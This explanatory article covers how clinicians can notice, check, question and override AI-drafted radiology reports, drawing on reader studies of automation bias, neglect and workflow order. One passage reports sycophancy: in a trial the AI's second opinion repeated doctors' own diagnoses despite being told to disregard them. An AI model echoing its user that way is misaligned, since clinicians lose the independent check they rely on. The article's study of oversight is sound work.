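# How clinicians can challenge AI that reads medical images and writes the report

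## What these systems do and what it takes to challenge them

Radiologists interpret medical images, such as X-rays and CT scans, and write reports for the doctors who ordered the scans. Software has helped with interpretation for years by marking suspicious spots or moving urgent scans up the queue. Newer software also drafts the report, which a clinician then edits and signs. It uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Some systems also answer the clinician's follow-up questions about the image or the draft. Regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), are now deciding whether companies may sell such software. Much depends on whether the clinician who signs the report can catch and reject a wrong conclusion.

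In an invented case, a patient comes to an emergency department short of breath and has a chest X-ray. The drafting system receives the image and a line of clinical history, but no earlier study. Its draft includes the sentence "Right pleural effusion, unchanged." The patient does have a right pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), but "unchanged" has no basis because the system had no earlier image for comparison. The draft also omits a small left pneumothorax (air around the lung) that is visible on the X-ray.

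This draft has one correct finding and two errors. "Unchanged" is an invented finding, a statement that neither the image nor the record supports (many papers call this a hallucination). The missing pneumothorax is an omission, a finding visible in the image but absent from the report. Both errors could matter to the patient. A new effusion needs an explanation, while an old, stable one may not, and a small pneumothorax can grow.

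### From image to draft

The image encoder in a vision-language model typically divides the X-ray into a grid of small squares and converts each square into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the square and its surroundings. Many encoders shrink the image first, which can obscure a hairline edge near the top of the lung when that edge is the only sign of a pneumothorax. Another layer converts the vectors into the form that the language model, the part that writes, uses for words, so that image and text can be combined in one sequence.

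The text in that sequence may include the reason for the scan, the patient's history and the reports on earlier studies. The encoder processes earlier images the same way as the new one. Products differ in how much of this information they use. The radiology AI company Harrison.ai says in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that it gives its model all of these texts and images.

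The language model then writes one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word). At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the software picks a likely one. With I for the images, C for the supplied text and w₁ to wₙ for the words of the report, the probability of the whole report is

P(w₁ … wₙ | I, C) = P(w₁ | I, C) × P(w₂ | w₁, I, C) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, I, C)

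Each word therefore depends on both the image and the words before it, and the formula does not guarantee that the image has more influence.

The probabilities come from training on past images and radiologists' reports on them. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes a study by Hong and colleagues, who used consecutive pairs of chest X-rays and reports collected from 42 hospitals between 2005 and 2023. Another model, KARA-CXR, learned from 8.8 million chest X-ray reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. Radiologists often have a patient's earlier scans when they write, so their reports are full of comparisons. A model trained on those reports learns that "unchanged" often follows "right pleural effusion", and it can produce the word even when it has received no earlier study.

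The same procedure can cause omissions. If the faint edge of the pneumothorax barely changes the probabilities, a basic model of this kind finishes the report without mentioning it, because it does not work through a checklist and rule each item in or out.

When a clinician asks a follow-up question, the system adds it after the image, the history and the draft, and the language model continues from there, word by word. If the clinician asks what the effusion is unchanged from, the model generates new text that fits the question and the draft. The model keeps no record of how it produced "unchanged", so the reply cannot draw on one.

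Some developers split the work among several programs. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs in which one program retrieves earlier studies, another analyses the image, a third drafts the report and a fourth proofreads it, while a controlling layer passes work between them. In controlled experiments, combining this kind of cross-checking with looking up reference material brought made-up findings close to zero, though the test sets were synthetic or curated. These designs also make a fault harder to trace, which the review calls compound opacity. In the invented case, a retrieval program might have fetched nothing and a drafting program might have gone ahead regardless, and the clinician would see the same finished sentence.

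### Marks and sentences

Older products give the clinician much less to challenge. AuntMinnie's *Vuno wins Korean approval for chest AI tool* describes Vuno Med Chest X-ray, a South Korean product that classifies lesions as normal or abnormal and highlights the suspect regions. It covers nodules, pneumothorax, effusions and interstitial opacities (shadowing in the tissue between the air sacs). Triage software does even less. Lunit's product, described in AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Lunit's AI-based chest x-ray triage software* (2021), moves X-rays with findings such as effusion and pneumothorax up the queue. Lunit put its sensitivity, the share of true cases that the software flags, at 94% to 96%, so it would miss four to six of every hundred true cases.

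To dispute a highlighted region, a clinician looks at it and decides whether the abnormality is there. Because the list of findings is short and the company has published an error rate, even the absence of a flag is rough evidence that those findings are absent.

A single sentence in a draft report can contain several claims. "Right pleural effusion, unchanged" includes a finding, a side and a comparison with an earlier study. The clinician can check the first two on the current image but needs the earlier study to check the third. Drafts may also include advice. Yi and colleagues describe a trauma case from a published proof of concept in which the software detected bleeding inside the skull, retrieved the patient's clotting tests, noted an abnormal result and wrote a report with a recommendation about neurosurgery. To challenge that report, a clinician needs the scan, the laboratory record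 and an opinion on when to call a surgeon.

The usual way of testing such products, one finding at a time, also doesn't work when there are so many possible claims. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Sham Sokka of the company DeepHealth points out that a drafting model may identify thousands of findings. It therefore has to avoid false statements as well as catch true abnormalities. Louis Blankemeier, who heads the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing every finding separately "would be infeasible". Clinicians therefore cannot expect a known error rate for each sentence.

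Both a detector and a system that drafts reports can miss a pneumothorax without leaving any sign of it, but a radiologist using a detector still writes the report. They have to write something about both lungs, the heart and the bones, which gives them a reason to look at each. A drafted report already looks complete. Blankemeier describes the radiologist's job as shifting from dictating the full report to quality control, editing and reviewing statements. A radiologist who only reviews the statements in a draft will not catch an omitted pneumothorax.

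### What is in use or under review in late 2026

Three drafting products are known to hold the US FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation. Cognita's chest X-ray model received it by early March 2026, reportedly as the first generative AI model in radiology (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc (2026) announced the designation of its product First Read on 25 June. The company intends First Read to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), but the designation applies to only four life-threatening ones. Harrison.ai's drafting software followed in late November.

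The designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, flexibility in trial design where appropriate and priority in review. The company still needs clearance to market the device. By Harrison.ai's count, only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation. Aidoc and Harrison.ai both describe their drafting products as investigational, and no product that drafts reports from images appears to have received US clearance by early December 2026.

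In September, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) classes as computer-aided detection. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, lists its uses as detecting and localising abnormalities. The clearance is easy to mistake for approval of a drafting system because both kinds of product rest on foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. For the purposes of a challenge, Chest XRay belongs with the older products.

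South Korea has gone further. Its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued guidance on approving generative AI devices in January 2025 (MFDS, 2025). By late June 2026 it had approved M4CXR, a Deepnoid product that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of finding (Kim, 2026). Deepnoid launched it commercially in July. The company says drafting takes 2.3 seconds on average (Edaily, 2026).

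American patients' scans already go through drafting systems too. Palmer found radiology practices using them in research studies that ethics boards had approved, and Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut was preparing to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. A team at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois built a drafting tool into its live workflow for X-rays. Documentation efficiency rose by an average of 15.5% with no loss of diagnostic accuracy, according to Physics World. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, drafts reports without interpreting the image itself. It takes the findings of other AI models that a practice has chosen and writes them into each radiologist's own template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). A clinician who disputes a Presto draft may therefore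 be disputing a finding from one of those other models.

The performance figures for the commercial products come mostly from the companies, and they measure speed or the quality of the draft. Cognita reports an 18% gain in interpretation efficiency from preliminary data. Harrison.ai ran a pilot reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions, and found that showing the draft cut reporting time by 49% (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In a separate internal validation across 14 types of finding, the company's drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Catching those would be a real benefit, but the radiologist and the draft both missed the other 37%. The left pneumothorax would be in that group if the radiologist also overlooked it.

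Deepnoid's retrospective, multicentre approval trial compared the rate of incorrect diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' own reports. The company found the drafts non-inferior, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. The trial assessed the drafts on their own. A radiologist who works from a draft might do better than either, or might pass on errors that an unaided reading would have avoided, and none of these figures shows which happens.

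Even the method for grading drafts is unsettled. In September 2026, the FDA awarded Cognita $1.29 million to develop a framework in which language models evaluate generated reports as a jury, across a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Cognita is therefore helping to develop the evaluation method for a type of product it also makes.

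### Three ways to misjudge a draft

Aidoc itself lists automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiology professor who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, raised the same worry with Palmer and asked whether radiologists might dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre reports.

Automation bias means following a machine's output when one's own examination of the evidence would have led to a different and correct answer. A radiologist shows automation bias by signing a draft that omits a pneumothorax they would have spotted unaided. If they would have missed it anyway, the draft didn't help, but it didn't cause the error either. The signed report looks identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know what comparable radiologists conclude about the same image without a draft.

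Automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias, is discounting a machine's output when it is right. For example, a radiologist might see an effusion described as "unchanged", know that there was no earlier study, and delete the whole sentence in frustration, including the correct finding of an effusion. Too little trust also slows radiologists down. Palmer notes that many detection and triage tools failed to catch on because they raised so many alerts that double-checking them took up radiologists' time. A warning that makes clinicians suspicious of every draft could reduce automation bias but increase neglect, so a fair test of the warning has to count both errors.

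Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one has seen, whether it came from a machine, a colleague or the radiologist's own first impression. With a draft on the screen, an anchored radiologist might soften "unchanged" to "probably unchanged" when the right correction is to delete it, or might study the right lung closely because the draft begins there. Anchoring can lead to automation bias, but it depends on which answer comes first, and a hospital can change that by showing the draft later.

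### The six steps of a challenge

Contestability means that people can dispute a system's output, with information to support their case and a way for the dispute to change the result. A full challenge to a draft report has six steps: notice, check, question, override, record and correct. The first three depend mainly on information, and the rest on what the clinician and the hospital can do about a disagreement.

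The clinician has to notice that something may be wrong, and the two errors in the invented case differ greatly in how easy they are to notice. The word "unchanged" appears in the draft, so a reader who knows which studies the system received can object to it without opening the image. A reader who does not know may assume that the system found an old X-ray somewhere. Nothing in the draft hints at the pneumothorax, so the clinician has to look at the left lung independently of the draft.

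Clinicians check a doubtful point by comparing it with the evidence. For the pneumothorax, they look at the image, perhaps enlarging it or adjusting the contrast. For the word "unchanged", they search the hospital's archive, which may hold an earlier X-ray that never reached the system. If the effusion looks the same on that X-ray, "unchanged" was correct only by luck, and the system still has a fault.

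The clinician can also question the system, for example, by asking which earlier study it used or whether there is air around the left lung. An answer is useful if it points to something the clinician can verify. Otherwise, it is only more generated text, however fluent. Asking questions therefore cannot replace the clinician's own check, and a clinician who is already certain can skip the questions.

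Overriding the system means rejecting or replacing its conclusion. Here the radiologist overrides only part of the report, keeping the mention of the effusion, deleting "unchanged" and adding the pneumothorax. This takes a few seconds of typing if the software allows free editing and the radiologist has the time and authority to make the changes.

A record of the correction shows that the signed report differed from the draft, and why. Without it, the hospital has only the correct final report, which doesn't show that the system missed a pneumothorax or how often it misses them.

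Correcting a report includes telling everyone who relied on the wrong version. An emergency doctor may have read the draft before the radiologist did and decided that the patient could go home, so someone has to phone the doctor as well as edit the file. The people who maintain the system also need to be told, so they can find out why it reported a comparison when there was no earlier study to compare, and whether it is doing the same for other patients.

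## Deciding when the clinician sees the AI's conclusion

A hospital that installs a drafting system has to choose when to show the radiologist the AI's draft. The simplest choice is to show it as soon as the images open and let the radiologist edit it into the final report. The hospital can also hold the draft back until the radiologist has looked at the images and noted what they see. Or it can give the AI and the radiologist different tasks or different patients, so they seldom judge the same image together.

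The choice of arrangement could change the outcome for the invented patient, who has a right effusion and a small left pneumothorax that the draft omits. If the radiologist sees the draft first, they save most of the typing but read about the right lung before looking at the left. If they read the X-ray first, they have searched both lungs before they learn that the draft mentions only one, and any pneumothorax they noted stays in the report unless they delete it. That search takes some of the time the draft should save. If the work is divided, the outcome depends on which part the AI does. A radiologist who finds the abnormalities and leaves only the wording to the AI should be about as likely to see the pneumothorax as one working without AI. But if the AI clears X-rays that it classes as normal, a radiologist might never see the X-ray of a patient whose only abnormality is a small pneumothorax.

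### How far a wrong suggestion pulls a reader

Much of the evidence comes from AI that marks or grades an image rather than writing about it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the researchers had supplied but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

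When the suggested grade was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right one about 80% of the time, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced group got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced group 24.8% and the very experienced group 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

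Every mammogram in the experiment came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided reading of the 12 misleading cases for comparison, and some of them may have been harder than the rest. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that no patient's care depended on the answers and that wrong suggestions were far more frequent than in products on the market. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens in a clinic, but they do show that bad advice can mislead even clinicians with long experience. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

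Experience seems to help more against false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for brain aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on 20 scans. The radiologists were told to view the AI's marks before the original images, and half of the scans had at least one false mark. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Each session included both kinds of reading, so practice could not favour either one.

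Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the spots that the AI falsely marked. With the marks on the screen, that fell to 7 of 30. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. But the marks also raised the share of real aneurysms that the least experienced readers found from 69% to 100%, and hiding the AI's output from them altogether would have lost that gain.

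Many of the readers in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such confidence is misplaced. Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same ones six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something in 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

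On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. A typical reader found about ten of the fourteen cancers alone and five or six with AI. On the false alarms, the readers' specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly left alone, rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI.

The software gives each mark a suspicion score out of 100 and displays any mark that scores 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three false marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something for recall when they read it alone, but only two did so with the software. The false marks may have helped because a low score on a spot that already looked suspicious reassured readers.

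The eye tracking recorded smaller changes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one place) a second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the software had not highlighted the right area. That may well be part of the reason, but the change in eye movements is small compared with a loss of four or five cancers in fourteen. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because it carried no mark.

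The order of the readings is a bigger problem. Everyone read unaided first, so any other change between the two rounds could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. If readers had become less willing to recall women the second time, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity risen, which is the pattern Taib and colleagues found on these cases. The software may have caused that shift, but it would have been easier to tell if aided and unaided readings had been mixed within each session, as Kim and colleagues did.

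The test set also differed from routine screening. Two thirds of the cases were cancers, whereas a screening programme finds cancer in roughly five or six of every thousand women, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. People tend to miss things that seldom appear (the "low prevalence effect" in the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*), so readers may have been more alert in this test than they would be in routine screening. They may also have trusted the software less after seeing it fail repeatedly. Both would make the experiment understate the harm from a miss, while the fixed order could have exaggerated it. The 32-point figure is therefore rough, though it is the best available for this situation.

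Jessie Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands found a more favourable result when twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. AI improved their overall ability to separate cancers from normal cases, but did not change reading time, or sensitivity and specificity at the usual cut-off (Hall, 2025). The radiologists spent more time on the areas the AI had marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Focusing on the marked areas works well when the marks are right, so the balance of benefit and harm depends on how often the AI misses something.

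### When help turns into harm

A simple calculation makes this concrete. Suppose that AI costs readers 32 points of sensitivity on the cancers it misses, as in the Nottingham study, and adds 8 points on the cancers it marks. The 8 is an assumption, chosen for illustration. If m is the share of cancers that the AI misses, the net change in the readers' sensitivity, in percentage points, is

8 × (1 − m) − 32 × m = 8 − 40m

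Readers find the same number of cancers with or without the AI when it misses 20% of them (m = 0.2). They find more with the AI if it misses a smaller share, and fewer if it misses a larger share. For example, if the AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, readers using it find 72 more of the 900 it catches and 32 fewer of the 100 it misses, a net gain of 40. If it misses 300, they find 56 more of the 700 it catches and 96 fewer of the 300 it misses, a net loss of 40.

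The break-even point is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, and it is sensitive to both. With a gain of 4 points instead of 8, AI does net harm once it misses more than 11% of cancers. That limit rises to a third if the gain is 16 points, or if the gain stays at 8 and the loss is halved to 16.

Whether a real product misses few enough cancers depends on which cancers are counted. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. With 39 months of follow-up, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, so it missed 46% of the cancers, far more than a fifth. But the first human reader's sensitivity was only 43.7% by the same count, probably because many of those cancers were invisible or absent when the women had their mammograms. AI cannot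 make a reader overlook a cancer that nobody could have seen, so m should cover only the cancers that an unaided reader had a chance of finding. A hospital would have to estimate m from its own cases.

A manufacturer can lower m by setting the software to mark more, but this also has drawbacks. In the Nottingham study, median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The calculation also leaves out any extra false alarms.

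### Starting from a draft

Prefilled reports raise the same problem and are closer to the drafting products. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of eight readers at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. Two were medical students and six were residents (doctors training in radiology). The readers reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays in three sessions. In the first, they typed a report in their own words. In the second, they filled in a template with a menu for each of a few findings, such as effusion and an enlarged heart. In the third, an AI model had already filled in the template, and the readers could change its entries.

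Average reporting time per X-ray was 88 seconds with free text, 37 seconds with the empty template, and 25 seconds with the template prefilled by AI. The empty template therefore accounts for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. Among the four more experienced residents, the AI's extra saving, from 24 to 19 seconds, was not statistically significant.

Accuracy improved only when the template included the AI's entries. The researchers measured agreement with a panel of six radiologists on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers scored 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the empty template and 0.71 with the prefilled one. The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers must have rejected some correct entries. The researchers had introduced the model as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it. On average, this looks more like automation neglect than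 automation bias. But the scores combine correct and incorrect entries, so they do not show how often readers left an incorrect one in place.

The readers' eyes also made fewer jumps across the X-ray, averaging 205 with free text, 123 with the empty template and 97 with the prefilled one. Khoobi and colleagues interpret this as more efficient searching, but the readers may also have searched less, particularly the four beginners, whose eyes rested on the image for 28 seconds with free text and only 9 with the prefilled template. Here too, much of the change appeared with the empty template, and the eye-tracking differences between the empty and prefilled versions were not statistically significant.

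With both templates, readers looked less at the tops of the lungs, where a small pneumothorax may show, and neither template had a field for it. This is a concern for the invented patient. A list of findings can draw a radiologist's attention away from anything not on it, even before an AI fills it in.

The Aachen study has the same weakness as the Nottingham one, because all the readers used the three methods in the same order. Its AI was also a conventional image classifier that chose from a fixed list of grades, whereas a vision-language model can make many more kinds of mistake.

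*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether radiologists catch mistakes in prose. The language model GPT-4 wrote simulated drafts of chest CT reports from the original reports. In half of the cases, the draft contained one to three deliberately inserted errors, such as a false finding or an omission. One qualified radiologist and two residents each reported 20 scans, editing a draft for half of them and a standard template describing a normal chest for the rest.

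Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found an average of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 without. That is about eight errors in 30 reports against eleven in 29, far too few to show whether the drafts helped or whether the readers caught the seeded errors reliably. The time saving was also uneven, and one reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds.

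The comparison was with a template that describes a normal chest, which is also finished text, so a radiologist who overlooks something will sign an omission whichever document they start from. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which would have drawn attention to an invented effusion but not to a pneumothorax the draft had left out. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which develops drafting software.

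*First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*, by Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, tested drafts from that company's own system. Seven radiologists each read 50 scans, alternating between working from a draft and reporting unaided. When the other readers' consensus was that an acute condition was present, a radiologist agreed with them 86% of the time when using a draft and 63% of the time without one. Drafts also raised radiologists' confidence and reduced their mental effort. But the consensus came from the other radiologists' reports, many of which were based on the same AI's drafts. People who edit the same text will tend to agree, including about its mistakes, so the rise in agreement is weak evidence of a rise in accuracy. None of these short experiments could show whether radiologists accept more of a draft as they get used to the system.

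### Reading first, then opening the draft

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and says this is the protection against anchoring that takes the least effort. An assessment of an MRI tool, described in a Time essay, ended with the same advice.

The closest test on images used animals' X-rays. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared showing AI findings to 19 veterinary radiologists from the start with showing them only after a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. In the break-even calculation, deciding first would shrink both the 32 and the 8, and whether patients gain depends on which shrinks more.

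*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, used a customised version of GPT-4 to work through up to six written cases without images. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as reference sites, then gave the AI the case and their answers and decided whether to revise them.

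Doctors in the second group scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly.

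This is evidence against assuming that reading first always produces better answers. However, the AI scored 87% on its own, so following it was usually a good idea. An independent reading should help when the AI is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to test that.

Having the doctors record their answers before they saw the AI's did let the researchers compare them with their later ones, which the other order doesn't allow. After the AI's input, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, so in about 8% of cases a doctor had given a better answer alone. A hospital that records provisional findings could look for the same pattern in its own reports.

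The trial also exposed a fault in the AI's second opinion, which partly repeated the doctor's own. The AI received the doctor's answers along with the case and seems to have anchored on them, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% when it had the doctor's answers and in 3% when it did not. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

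Drafting systems can fairly easily keep the radiologist's findings and the AI's independent. The AI can write its draft when the images arrive, before the radiologist has entered anything, and the software can hide the draft until the radiologist has recorded their findings. Because the two sets of findings are independent, a disagreement between them is worth investigating.

The extra time depends on how much the radiologist has to write before seeing the AI's conclusion. Writing a complete report would use up most of the time the AI's draft saves, but writing "right effusion, left pneumothorax" takes a few seconds. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. It rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the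 instructions. Judging by the Aachen figures, the delay may be shorter for chest X-rays, since filling in the empty template took 12 seconds longer than correcting the prefilled one. A department that asked for the template first and then revealed the AI's entries might add about that much time, plus the time needed to compare the two.

Another option is for the radiologist to identify the findings and the AI to write them up. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that AI should draft the impression, the summary at the end of a report, from findings that the radiologist has confirmed or that link to evidence. If the radiologist must confirm every finding first, the draft cannot bias the radiologist's search of the image, and it still saves typing. But the AI then provides no second look at the image, so a pneumothorax that the radiologist overlooks will be missing from the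 report unless a separate check afterwards catches it.

### Dividing the work

In an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research go further and propose role separation, in which the AI and the radiologist have distinct responsibilities. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three possible arrangements. In the first, the AI does preparatory work, such as gathering the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist goes first and the AI then writes the report and follow-up recommendations. In the third, the department assigns some cases to the AI alone, some to radiologists and the rest to both. A hospital could switch between these, for instance having the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and the radiologist go first when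 teaching residents.

The argument for separating the work of AI and clinicians rests on the disappointing results of shared reading. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study in which Rajpurkar's team had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and its uncertain advice made radiologists worse. Rajpurkar therefore suggests letting AI read the cases where it is confident and giving the rest to clinicians, with AI help only when they are unsure. The editorial, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, presents separation as a way to avoid both automation bias and automation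 neglect.

Others accept the results but draw a different conclusion. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that such findings show a need to train clinicians to use AI better. Nina Kottler of the practice group Radiology Partners said that the group's evaluations of thousands of examinations found that AI and physicians catch different abnormalities. If so, separating them gives up some of what each would add. *Beyond autonomy* likewise argues for AI as a teammate to doctors rather than an independent reader. The two camps partly agree, since Langlotz also thinks AI might work unsupervised on screening images that are almost certainly normal.

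Rajpurkar told Orenstein that the evidence of bias and neglect comes from fairly narrow tools, and that the findings might differ for models able to detect many conditions at once. He co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which is building such models, but that doesn't invalidate his point. It applies directly to drafting systems, because a radiologist might respond quite differently to a full report than to a single score.

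In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave second readings of mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had marked them. The final decision was correct in 80.8% of readings when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The gap arose mostly because the AI had marked more healthy tissue. Among equally accurate first readings, though, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI.

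That seems to conflict with the experiment that Sánchez cites, in which the source of the advice made little difference. The discrepancy may be partly because Sossavi and colleagues' second readers mainly corrected the AI's false alarms, which experienced readers also handled well in the Nottingham and aneurysm studies. When second readers were told who had made the first reading, the share of errors they corrected rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. A hospital that passes AI findings along a chain of readers could make this inexpensive change.

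The largest test of allocation is MASAI, a randomized trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme. AI-supported reading replaced the usual reading by two radiologists, and about 90% of mammograms went to a single radiologist with AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that were found between screening rounds, which would have increased if radiologists using AI had missed many more cancers, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without).

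These numbers are stronger evidence than any of the small reader studies because they come from real patients, with cancer at its normal frequency. They show that a programme can give AI a large part in deciding how radiologists spend their time and still find more cancers. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the numbers do not support leaving radiologists out. It is also unclear from them how much of the benefit came from allocating cases and how much from the AI's marks.

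Removing the human reader creates a different problem. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested a system in which eye specialists review only the images that the AI flags. If the AI clears an image by mistake, no specialist in that workflow sees it, so nobody can notice the error. Sensitivity fell for two of the three diseases, diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration. Flagging more images recovered some of the lost sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy with few extra reviews, but for macular degeneration it recovered little and added much more work.

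## Checking a generated report against the image

A radiologist has to compare the draft report with the image, whether or not they read the X-ray before seeing the draft. Proofreading the text is not enough, because some errors can be found only by checking the image.

### Errors and how they show themselves

If a draft invents a finding, such as a nodule in the right lung, the radiologist can at least look there and see that it is absent. Sometimes the error is clear from the text alone. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that mentioned communication with a physician, although the model had received only an X-ray.

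A draft can also put a real finding on the wrong side or give it the wrong severity. These errors are easy to miss because most of the sentence is true. A radiologist who has just seen a right-sided effusion may take "left pleural effusion" as confirmation. Chest X-rays appear as if the patient were facing the viewer, with the right lung on the viewer's left, which makes a swapped side easier to overlook. Severity is more a matter of judgement because no sharp line separates a small effusion from a moderate one.

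A clinician can catch a false comparison, such as "unchanged" in the invented case, only by checking the earlier study or a list of what the system received.

Misplaced certainty is harder to spot. A draft may call a possible pneumonia definite, or hedge about something obvious. Image quality is a useful guide to how certain a report should be. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees reasoning aloud about chest X-rays. The readers expressed uncertainty in 44% of readings when the image was good and 84% when it was poor, so a confident sentence about a poor image is worth rechecking.

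An omission is the hardest error to catch from the text because there is no wrong word to question. Reports often leave out normal structures by house style, so if a draft does not mention the left lung, the lung may have looked normal or the model may have missed something. If the draft in the invented case had stated "no pneumothorax", it would have been just as wrong, but the radiologist would have known what to check.

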